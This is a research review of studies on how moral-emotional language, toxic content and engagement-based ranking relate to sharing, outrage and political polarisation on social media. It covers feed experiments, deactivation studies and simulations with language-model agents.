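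Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, answered part of this criticism by registering their analysis plan in advance. They tested another 849,266 messages and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and estimated the increase at 12% per word, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 19%.

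Word lists may also be too crude. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify moral content in all nine sets of tweets from the 2017 and 2021 papers. Moral content was associated with more sharing in seven of them, including #MeToo. This work is still in progress. The effects it reports are much larger than the 12%, but they are not comparable because the researchers measured moral content rather than the number of moral-emotional words.

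The correlation between moral-emotional words and sharing now looks solid, though smaller than the original 20%. It doesn't show that adding such a word would make a tweet spread further, because a shocking event can both lead people to write "murder" and give them a reason to share the news. Registering the analysis in advance stops researchers from picking the most favourable result, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

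Experiments can test whether moral-emotional language makes people more likely to share a message, because the researchers choose the wording. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, found that such language increased people's intention to share. Participants also saw partisans who shared these messages as more committed to their own side, but as less open-minded and less worthwhile for people on the other side to talk to. Sharing them therefore benefits someone who cares mainly about what their own side thinks. However, briefly making people more conscious of their political identity did not consistently increase sharing, so the evidence that loyalty motivates sharing is weaker than the evidence that the language increases it.

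### Posts about the other side

Mentioning political opponents predicts sharing better than moral-emotional language does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted politicians' names and labels such as "leftist" or "right-wing", separating references to the poster's own side from references to the other side.

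| Each additional word of this type | Change in shares or retweets |
|---|---|
| Refers to the other side | +67% |
| Refers to the author's own side | No clear change |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

Words about the other side were associated with an increase of 99% for members of Congress and 41% for news organisations. General labels alone were associated with an increase of 91%, so the result did not depend on a few divisive names.

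Counting names does not measure hostility, because a post can name an opponent just to report news. One of the most shared posts from a liberal news organisation, for example, announced that President Trump had been impeached. The evidence of hostility towards the other side comes from readers' reactions on Facebook. Each word about the other side was associated with more than twice as many angry-face reactions, while words about the author's own side were associated with more "love" reactions.

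These are correlations too, and the platforms' ranking may account for some of them. For much of this period, Facebook gave extra weight to angry-face reactions, which could have shown posts that drew them to more people and increased their shares. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how the algorithms contributed.

The pattern also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* studied posts by partisan accounts around the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump on 13 July 2024 and the end of Joe Biden's campaign eight days later. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but immediately after each event, solidarity with the threatened side became a much better predictor than before.

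### How likes teach people to express outrage

People may also learn to express more outrage because others reward it. The simplest theory of how this happens is reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has brought them more reward than they expected. A basic version of the rule is:

**new expectation = old expectation + α × (likes received − old expectation)**

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast a person learns. Suppose Ruth expects 4 likes for anything she posts, and her angry comment about the landlord gets 14. If α is 0.2, she now expects 6 likes for an angry post. If the next one also gets 14, she expects 7.6. Her piano recordings still get 4, so angry posts look increasingly worthwhile. This can happen without her being aware of it, and she may feel no angrier than before.

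*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), by Brady and colleagues, analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Something other than the feedback might have caused the increase, so the researchers also ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, in which they controlled the feedback. In these experiments, rewarding outrage led people to express more of it.

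The same study found that people also learn from what others around them post. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* explains that likes and shares had the most influence on users whose networks were politically moderate. In a more extreme network, where outrage is common, a newcomer can see how to behave by reading a few posts, so likes add less information than they would in a moderate network.

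### Misjudging how angry other people are

Learning from other people's posts works badly if readers misjudge what those people feel. Brady, Luo and colleagues tested whether readers do this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023). They asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing particular tweets, then asked other people to judge that outrage from the tweets. The readers consistently thought the writers were more outraged than the writers had reported. In further experiments, this mistake led people to overestimate how angry whole groups were and how much those groups disliked each other.

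Some of the gap might come from authors playing down their anger when a researcher asked about it. But a written message also lacks the tone of voice and facial expression that might show a friend is only mildly annoyed.

Readers can misjudge how angry a group is even if they interpret every post correctly, because some people post far more than others. If 5 people in a network of 100 each write 20 angry posts a day and the other 95 each write one calm post, there will be 100 angry posts and 95 calm ones. Just over half the posts are angry, though only 5% of the people are. Anyone who judges what is normal by counting posts will greatly overestimate how common anger is, and may start writing angrier posts to fit in.

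In *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, Van Bavel (2026) argues that something similar has happened on real platforms, where a small number of extreme users dominate discussion and distort everyone else's picture of public opinion. Research that Brady has shared supports part of this argument. The most partisan users are more likely to post about politics. Moral language has also increased over time, partly because individual users adopted more of it. In addition, the users who moralised most became more active while calmer users withdrew, which makes the average post angrier even if nobody changes how they write.

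### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether hostile posts hold people's attention by hiding some of them and seeing whether people used the platforms less. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, in July 2022. The participants installed a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on their computers. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from 391 randomly chosen participants, without notifying them, and continued for six weeks.

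A machine-learning model scored each post, comment and reply from 0 to 1 by estimating the share of people who would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3. This removed 6.6% of the text that the platforms tried to show the treatment group and cut its average toxicity by 73% compared with the control group. Toxicity overlaps with outrage but is not the same thing, so the filter would miss a politely worded accusation and might hide a friendly message full of swearing.

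| Change caused by hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Advertisements per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%), weak evidence | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened per day | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

An index that combined time, content viewed, reactions, posts, visits, clicks and advertisements fell by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms. If engagement followed a bell curve, that would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The researchers estimate that Facebook and Twitter lost about $440 in advertising revenue across all users during the experiment. The counts of advertisements and content viewed included what the extension hid, so the falls were not just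 a result of hiding content. The mix of topics barely changed, so people did not lose interest merely because they saw less politics.

The evidence for the overall fall is not especially strong. The index that the researchers specified in advance was narrower and fell by only 0.032 standard deviations. When they calculated uncertainty in a way that allows for each person behaving similarly from day to day, the result for the broader index across all platforms became only marginally significant. The results for Facebook and for the toxicity of users' own posts were more robust. The participants were also heavy desktop users, and the sample had a larger share of Democrats than Twitter as a whole.

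Hiding toxic text had little clear effect on how often people liked, posted or reposted, although it led them to open fewer comment sections. People seem willing to look at a nasty argument without publicly endorsing it. A ranking system that rewards time and clicks may therefore gain more from toxic posts than one that rewards likes.

The treatment group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. This almost matched the drop in its time on Facebook and YouTube combined. A platform that removes toxic posts may therefore lose users' time to its rivals. The participants also posted less from Twitter's mobile app, so they had not merely switched to their phones.

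The fall in users' own toxicity fits the idea that people copy the behaviour they see, but these users may just have had fewer insults to answer. In a survey at the end of the experiment, the two groups gave seven posts similar toxicity ratings. This is some evidence that the experiment didn't change what people regarded as acceptable, though only about half the participants responded.

### Curiosity is not enjoyment

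Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 4,120 Americans to find out why toxic posts hold attention. They told participants they were recruiting someone to transcribe 100 social media posts, and asked them to practise on two. The second post varied at random. One group saw a post whose author hated Black people, and another saw one whose author hated Mondays. A third group saw a crude insult, and a fourth saw "You are very misguided". Everyone could click to read the comments, but gained nothing by doing so.

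People who saw a toxic version were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, compared with an average of 34%. The increase was 9.4 points for the hateful post and a statistically uncertain 2.8 points for the insult. Participants remembered the toxic and milder versions equally well, so closer attention alone probably doesn't explain the extra clicks. The researchers attribute them to curiosity.

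The hateful post attracted more clicks even though people enjoyed it less. People who had seen it rated their practice posts 24 out of 100 for entertainment, compared with 35 among those who had seen the post about Mondays. Those who had seen the hateful post also asked for 62 cents more to transcribe 100 similar posts, on top of about $13. The insult, by contrast, raised the entertainment rating from 34 to 39 and did not change how much money people wanted.

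A company that judged the hateful post by its clicks would conclude that people liked it. The evidence that it made them worse off is only suggestive, because the 62-cent difference was not statistically significant without the pilot study. The six-week experiment found no clear change in well-being, but too few people answered the final survey to rule one out. The researchers emphasise curiosity in the abstract of their 2026 revision and make no claim there about welfare.

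*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows that a platform funded by advertising can profit from posts that make its users worse off, if those posts lead people to spend longer there. In the model, a platform that charges for subscriptions has no such incentive, because harmful posts reduce what people will pay. This assumes that users don't join mainly because other people have, which is probably not true of the students who felt trapped on TikTok.

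### Outrage in a good cause

Toxicity scores and word counts don't measure whether the target deserved the anger. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (2016), a paper on waves of online criticism, argues that many people who join in want to improve the world. It compares them to people who punish wrongdoers even though it leaves them worse off. Ruth may have shared the video because she hoped public anger would help the family get their home back.

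The British Psychological Society quotes Molly Crockett, senior author on the 2021 study of likes, as saying that outrage plays "a crucial role in social and political change". She warned that technology companies can therefore influence which movements succeed. If a platform suppressed every angry post, people could find it harder to expose real abuses, but rewarding them all could help campaigners with a weak case as much as those with a strong one.

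Outrage at a real wrong can also go too far when thousands of people express it. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (2017) suggests that a few strong critics can draw in others who happen to see their posts, until the combined punishment is greater than it should be. Ruth's comment might be a fair response to what the landlord did, but he would receive it along with everyone else's.

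## Do ranking algorithms add to the outrage?

Suppose Ruth opens X and finds four furious posts among the first ten. People she follows may have written some of them, and friends may have reposted the others. To find out how much ranking contributed, researchers have to compare her feed with another one. They can use a chronological feed to measure what ranking adds to her own choice of accounts, or a random selection of all posts on the platform to measure what personalisation adds.

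Readers can favour low-quality news even where no algorithm ranks it. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than ten million posts with news links from seven platforms in January 2024. On every platform, a user's links to low-quality sources got more likes and shares than the same user's links to better ones. Links to the worst sources got about 7% more than links to the best. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts chronologically, so an algorithm can't be the whole explanation for what spreads. However, low-quality news is not the same as outrage, and much of the gap came from weak engagement with a few well-known newspapers.

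### Two feeds for the same person

The most direct test of what ranking adds is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Milli and colleagues. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed, hiding the page as it did so. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked participants how angry each tweet's author seemed, whether the author was hostile to the other political side, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others like it. Some people took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

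Each person judged both feeds, so differences between users can't explain the results. The amount of politics can't explain them either. Milli and colleagues found about the same number of political tweets in each feed, but those in the ranked feed were angrier.

On a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry), tweet authors' anger averaged 0.35 in the chronological feed and 0.55 in the ranked one, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the averages were 1.13 and 1.44, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations. Tweets hostile to the other side made up 8.5% of the chronological feed and 11.6% of the ranked one, a relative increase of more than a third.

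Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets, by 0.27 standard deviations, and worse about the other side, by 0.17. They also felt slightly happier. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers reported their reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes.

A chronological feed is also biased, towards whoever posts most often. News organisations were much more prominent in the chronological feeds, and Twitter's ranking reduced their presence more than that of other accounts. Some of the extra anger may therefore have come from replacing headlines with individuals' comments. If so, any ranking that held back frequent posters might have made the feed angrier, even if it didn't predict engagement.

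Other features of the study could make the measured effect too small. People had found some of the accounts they followed through earlier recommendations, so ranking had already influenced the chronological feed. If users had learned to write angrier tweets because these did well, both feeds would contain them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole, although the ranked feed was more hostile for both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

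### Ranking by what users ask for

Users were only slightly less keen on the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose than on those in the chronological feed, a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), they gave the ranked tweets an average of 0.47 and the chronological ones 0.52, so people wanted most of both.

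Milli and colleagues then used these answers to build a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted, choosing from the roughly twenty they had already rated. In another version, they took half a point off the score of any hostile tweet. Because the answers were a whole point apart, this mostly affected ties. The table compares each feed with the chronological one, in SD:

| | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets marked down |
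|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences removed most of the added anger, but largely by showing people fewer tweets from their opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents still made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking. People objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side. A company that gave users what they asked for might therefore show them a calmer feed with more like-minded content.

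Ranking hostile tweets lower cut attacks on opponents to 17% of political tweets, and the feed matched users' stated preferences as well as before. Apparently, many of the hostile tweets people wanted could be replaced with others they wanted at least as much. However, nobody used either of these feeds. The researchers assembled them from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, whereas a platform could choose from thousands.

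### Whose politics did Twitter amplify?

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared these users with a sample of the rest between April and August 2020. Several of the researchers worked for Twitter. They measured how much more likely people with ranked feeds were to see tweets by legislators in seven countries. An amplification of 0% means both groups were equally likely to see the tweets, and 100% means people with ranked feeds were twice as likely.

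Ranking amplified every major party. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany there was no clear difference. Yet a politician's party did not predict how much ranking amplified that politician's own tweets. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each user once, even if they see tweets from several of its members, so it depends on how much the members' audiences overlap.

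Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which is evidence against a general bonus for extremists. But moderates can also write angry tweets, and Huszár and colleagues did not measure anger. They also warn that people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had retweeted, which probably made the differences between the two groups look smaller.

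An average over all users can also hide how ranking affects particular readers. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that ranking gave a boost of about 22% to tweets from far-left accounts that its 51 far-left participants followed. The evidence on tone from this period is mostly observational. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) found that amplification was 10 to 15 percentage points higher for highly toxic tweets than in its baseline estimates.

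### Random posts on an Indian video app

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested personalisation on a platform where following people matters little. The platform, which appears under the pseudonym TipTop, resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users in India. From February 2023 to the end of the year, it showed 2 million randomly chosen users a random selection of posts in their language, while another 6 million kept the usual feed. Kalra analysed data from 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, who did not know about the experiment. The study focused on abuse of India's Muslim minority and used Google's Perspective software to identify toxic posts.

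| Outcome in the first month | Change with random posts |
|---|---|
| Time on the app | −35% |
| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | +18% |

The 27% fall in views of toxic posts exaggerates how much personalisation changed the mix of posts, because people also viewed fewer posts of every kind. Toxic posts made up about 8% of what the control group viewed, and random selection lowered that share by only 0.64 percentage points on average.

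The average change was small, but exposure fell for some users and rose for others. Users who had previously seen the most toxic content would have viewed 38 toxic posts in the month with the usual feed. With random posts, they viewed about half as many. Users who had previously seen the least viewed 13 instead of 10. Personalisation had been showing more hateful posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to everyone else.

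What people shared changed less than what they saw. The group used to the most toxic content shared 34% fewer toxic posts, though it viewed 49% fewer. The group used to the least shared no more than before, despite seeing more. Kalra explains this with a model in which people balance their own taste against what the feed suggests is normal:

**toxic share of what a user shares = (toxic share of the feed)^θ × (user's taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)**

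Here θ measures the feed's influence and lies between 0 and 1. Kalra estimates it at 0.16, so halving the proportion of toxic content in a feed would lower the proportion in what its user shares by only about 10%. But the model treats taste as fixed, so it can't show whether years of recommendations helped form it. A survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no difference in political attitudes between the groups.

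Users who had seen the most toxic content also reported spending more time on other platforms, where they may have found similar posts. A random feed is also a much bigger change than a chronological one. Many people who left probably did so because they were bored, since they lost the recipes and devotional videos they liked along with the hateful posts.

### How a few keen readers can move a ranking

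These comparisons show what a feed contains, but not how people's reactions change it over time. To study that process, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site whose ranking depends on what earlier readers did:

1. A reader sees ten articles about the same event, two from outlets at each of five political positions from extreme left to extreme right.
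2. The reader clicks on one. The chance of choosing an article depends on its place in the list and on how its outlet's politics compare with the reader's.
3. After opening the article, the reader says whether they would like or share it on social media.
4. The software gives the article points and reorders the list for the next reader.

A click earns 1 point, and a click followed by a like or share earns 1 + η, where η is the extra reward for active engagement. Left, centre and right readers can each have their own ranking. The software adds a reader's points in full to their own group's ranking and multiplies them by 1 − λ before adding them to the other groups' rankings. Everyone therefore sees the same list when λ is 0, and each group's list depends only on its own members when λ is 1.

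In 2025 the researchers showed 432 Americans lists of articles in random order to find out how people behave before any feedback. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People preferred outlets that shared their politics. After clicking, about half of those with the most extreme views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

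How often readers like or share what they open affects an article's ranking once likes and shares earn extra points. Suppose two articles get 100 clicks each, but the first article's readers like or share half of what they open and the second's 35%. If η, the number of extra points per like or share, is 0, each article earns 100 points. If η is 100, the first earns 5,100 and the second 3,600. The first article then moves up, so more of the moderate readers notice it and some of them click on it too.

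In simulations based on these estimates, raising either η or λ led readers to more extreme news and moved left-wing and right-wing readers' choices further apart. Personalisation had the stronger effect. D'Ignazi and colleagues then recruited 1,534 people to use lists that changed as they clicked. Some lists had neither personalisation nor extra points for likes, while others had both at full strength (λ = 1 and η = 100). Left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme outlets on their own side, and less often on centrist ones, when the lists had both features than when they had neither. Centrist readers' choices showed no clear change.

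The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but it compared only two extreme settings. It changed personalisation and the reward for likes together, so only the simulations separate their effects. Participants had to click on exactly one article, so they couldn't scroll past, as people commonly do. Each combination of topic and setting had only three independent lists, which is few when every click influences later ones. The study defines "polarisation" as the distance between what left- and right-leaning participants click on. It doesn't measure dislike, and an article from an extreme outlet isn't necessarily angry.

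### Simulated users on a simpler platform

If users create these patterns by themselves, changing the ranking may achieve little. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Can We Fix Social Media?* that the problem may lie in the basic structure of social media, where people build networks by reacting to posts and sharing them. Their evidence comes from a simulated platform with 500 users, each generated by a language model (GPT-4o-mini) from a biography based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The simulated users wrote posts about the news, reposted others' posts and chose whom to follow.

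The agents soon sorted themselves by party, with about 92% of follows staying within the same political group. The most popular tenth of agents had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan agents attracted slightly more followers and reposts, but the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.09, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in each. The simulation did not measure anger or hostility.

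Larooij and Törnberg say that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement. But in their basic version, half of each agent's timeline consisted of widely reposted posts by accounts it did not follow, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. A better test is the version that replaced those posts with recent ones. Attention became much more evenly spread, but the agents still sorted themselves by party, and the link between partisanship and influence grew stronger. This supports the idea that like-minded networks can form without engagement-based ranking, but we can't tell from it whether ranking adds outrage.

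They also tried five other changes, and none removed the patterns. Favouring posts that software rated as empathetic or well reasoned did most to weaken the link between partisanship and attention, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

The main doubt is whether the agents behave like people. A language model trained on a great deal of text about partisan Americans may simulate them as caricatures who never follow an opponent. Two other language models produced similar patterns, but they may share the same bias. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point for further research.

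A simulation is more convincing when researchers check it against people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) showed real posts from X to 13,835 agents and tested ways of getting them to engage with verified news. Adding news to the feed had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable human study, and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This is a good reason to use simulations to choose which changes to test on people first. It is much weaker support for predictions about networks that grow over thousands of steps, because small errors in the agents' choices can build up.

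### Which platforms, and when

The evidence that engagement-based ranking adds outrage is strongest for Twitter in early 2023. Researchers compared real feeds, holding constant the accounts each user followed, and found more anger in both the engagement-ranked tweets and the people who read them. The evidence for TipTop in the same year supports the narrower claim that personalisation showed more toxic posts to people already inclined to engage with them. TikTok may work similarly, but Kalra's results can't establish that.

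Evidence about X since then is thinner. Epstein and colleagues found that in autumn 2024 its ranking still tended to amplify values that users did not share, but their study was about values, not anger. X has since rewritten its ranking system and changed the weight on replies to reduce ragebait, so the 2023 figures may no longer apply. Researchers could check by repeating the comparison of two feeds for the same person, if X gave them access to the data.

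## Do social media and their algorithms polarise people?

In 2023, Twitter users felt slightly worse about the other party just after reading tweets chosen by the platform's ranking algorithm. That feeling may pass within the hour, but critics claim that feeds make people lastingly more hostile to the other side. Researchers have tested this claim by comparing groups and countries that took up social media at different rates, paying people to leave a platform, and changing the feeds of people who stayed.

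### Who became more polarised

If social media caused most of the growth in polarisation, the people who use it most should have polarised most. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) tested this by comparing American age groups on an index of nine measures, including the gap between how warmly people rated their own side and the other, and how often they voted for the same party in presidential and House elections. In 2012, 80% of adults under 40 used social media, compared with fewer than 20% of those aged 75 or over. Yet between 1996 and 2012 the index rose by only 0.05 in the younger group and by 0.38 in the older one.

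The old polarised more than seven times as much as the young. Social media hardly existed in 1996, so the 2012 figures for its use also measure how much that use had grown in each group. If polarisation had grown in proportion to social media use, the young would have polarised at least four times as much as the old.

The argument is weaker for the internet as a whole. If internet use drives polarisation, polarisation should grow most in the groups whose use grows most, and young people did not have the larger increase. Older people started with less access, but their access grew about as fast as younger people's until 2008 and faster after that.

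The published version of the study, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), added the 2016 election and compared over-65s with adults under 40. Polarisation rose more among the older group on seven of its eight measures. The measure closest to affective polarisation grew three times as fast among the over-65s, according to Brown University's *Web use does not account for the rapid growth in political polarization* (2017).

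These comparisons don't prove that social media has no effect. Gentzkow, in *Is Social Media to Blame?*, accepts that it may polarise the young while something else polarises the old. It could also affect people who never use it, through television or conversations with younger relatives. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the three economists reply that these indirect effects would have to be quite large relative to the direct effect for the internet to be the main cause of polarisation.

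That reply is convincing if the effect passes from person to person, since a grandmother is unlikely to become more hostile through her grandson's feed than he does, but less so if politicians and broadcasters respond to social media. When a party writes angrier posts because Facebook's ranking rewards them, as one Polish party said it had, its politicians may also sound angrier on television, which older people watch more than younger people do.

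### Twelve countries with the internet

If social media polarises people, it should have done so in more than one rich democracy, since it spread through all of them. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys from 12 countries, some dating from the late 1960s. The table gives the average change in affective polarisation per decade, in points on a 100-point scale.

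| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
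| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarisation fell in half of the countries, and it did not rise faster where internet use grew faster. In an early draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that causes more distinctive to the United States, such as growing racial divisions and partisan cable news, fit the pattern better than the internet does. The more cautious published paper reports that polarisation rose more where politicians had moved further apart, but 12 countries are too few to separate one cause from another.

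The last two columns give more support to the claim that social media polarises people. In 11 of the 12 countries, the trend after 2000 was more upward, or less steeply downward, than the trend before it. The American trend more than tripled. Something that spread everywhere after 2000 could have caused this, and social media is an obvious candidate. But most of the later trends are based on only three to seven surveys, and only the American rise and the German fall are statistically clear. The country data are therefore evidence against social media as the main cause of a forty-year trend, but they are much less informative about whether it has added to polarisation recently.

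Other research does point to some effect. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most studies link heavier use of digital media to more polarisation, and that the causal studies largely agree, at least for established democracies. Its results vary, however. In one experiment, showing people opposing views on Twitter made them more polarised, while in another, giving people news from the other side on Facebook for two months reduced affective polarisation.

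*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* compared the same people at different times and found that their polarisation was 0.03 SD higher when they had been using Twitter. Political news might have both sent them to Twitter and annoyed them, so Twitter may not have caused the increase. Still, an effect this small could exist in every country without being visible in a chart of national averages.

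### Paying people to leave

An experiment avoids the problem that people choose whether to use social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and co-authors paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The experiment had 2,897 participants. Leaving Facebook reduced ideological polarisation, which the researchers call issue polarisation, by 0.10 standard deviations. It also reduced affective polarisation by 0.06 standard deviations, but chance could explain a difference of that size.

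Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran a much larger version with Meta's help. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% to stay off it for six weeks before the presidential election. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so everyone experienced leaving, and the comparison measures the effect of the other five weeks.

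Some people came back early and gave up the money. On a typical day, 15% to 20% of the group paid to leave used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect of leaving completely:

**effect of leaving = difference between the groups ÷ share of use that the payment removed**

The payment removed about 83% of use, so a difference of 0.025 SD between the groups would imply an effect of 0.03.

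Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Issue polarisation did not change on either platform, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 0.04 SD. The researchers suggest that people may have encountered politics everywhere during a presidential campaign, or that the experiment may have asked about different issues from those in the 2018 study.

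Allcott and colleagues describe the effects on polarisation as close to zero. That is fair for an individual, but they also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If the Facebook estimate is right, five weeks off the platform reduced affective polarisation by about as much as it grows nationally in a year and a half. The data are also consistent with almost no effect, or with one equal to three years of growth. All the estimates from 2018 and 2020 point in the same direction, so a small effect of social media on affective polarisation is somewhat more likely than none.

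### What people lost and gained by leaving

People who left Facebook in 2020 scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on news knowledge. For example, they were less likely to know that agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, or that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. The 2018 experiment found a fall of similar size.

Leaving Facebook may also have protected people from false stories. People who left were slightly better (by 0.042 SD) at telling true claims from misinformation, and less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. The overall improvement was too uncertain to pass the stricter test. It partly offset the loss of other political knowledge, so an index of all political knowledge showed no clear change.

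People who left were also less politically active, by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were just as likely to vote. A platform that gets people to sign petitions and follow the news may benefit a democracy even if it also makes them slightly more hostile, and measuring polarisation alone would not capture that benefit.

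The effects on well-being were small but clearer than those on affective polarisation. Well-being rose by 0.09 SD in the 2018 experiment. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), which uses the 2020 experiment, reports improvements of 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

All of these results come from people who were willing to leave for the money. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users to find its 19,857 participants, and people unwilling to give up Facebook for six weeks would have declined. The people who left also spent some of the time they saved on other apps. Those who gave up Instagram spent more than half of it on apps such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of giving up feeds altogether.

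### Changing the feed during the 2020 election

Deactivating Facebook cuts people off from their friends and groups there as well as from its ranking algorithm. Other teams in the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics therefore left people on the platform and changed what they saw for about three months. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists the collaboration's papers. Three of them, published on the same day in July 2023, report experiments on the feed. They are *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* and *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, both by Guess and co-authors, and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Nyhan and co-authors.

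| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw or did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Less time on the platforms; more political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources; less knowledge of the news | None detected |
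| About a third less content from like-minded sources | About 23,000 on Facebook | More content from the other side; less uncivil language | None detected |

The changes altered what participants saw and, with the chronological feed, how long they stayed on the platform. The researchers had expected some of these changes to affect polarisation. The results are strong evidence against the popular idea that a platform could quickly reduce hostility between the parties by switching off its algorithm or breaking up people's echo chambers.

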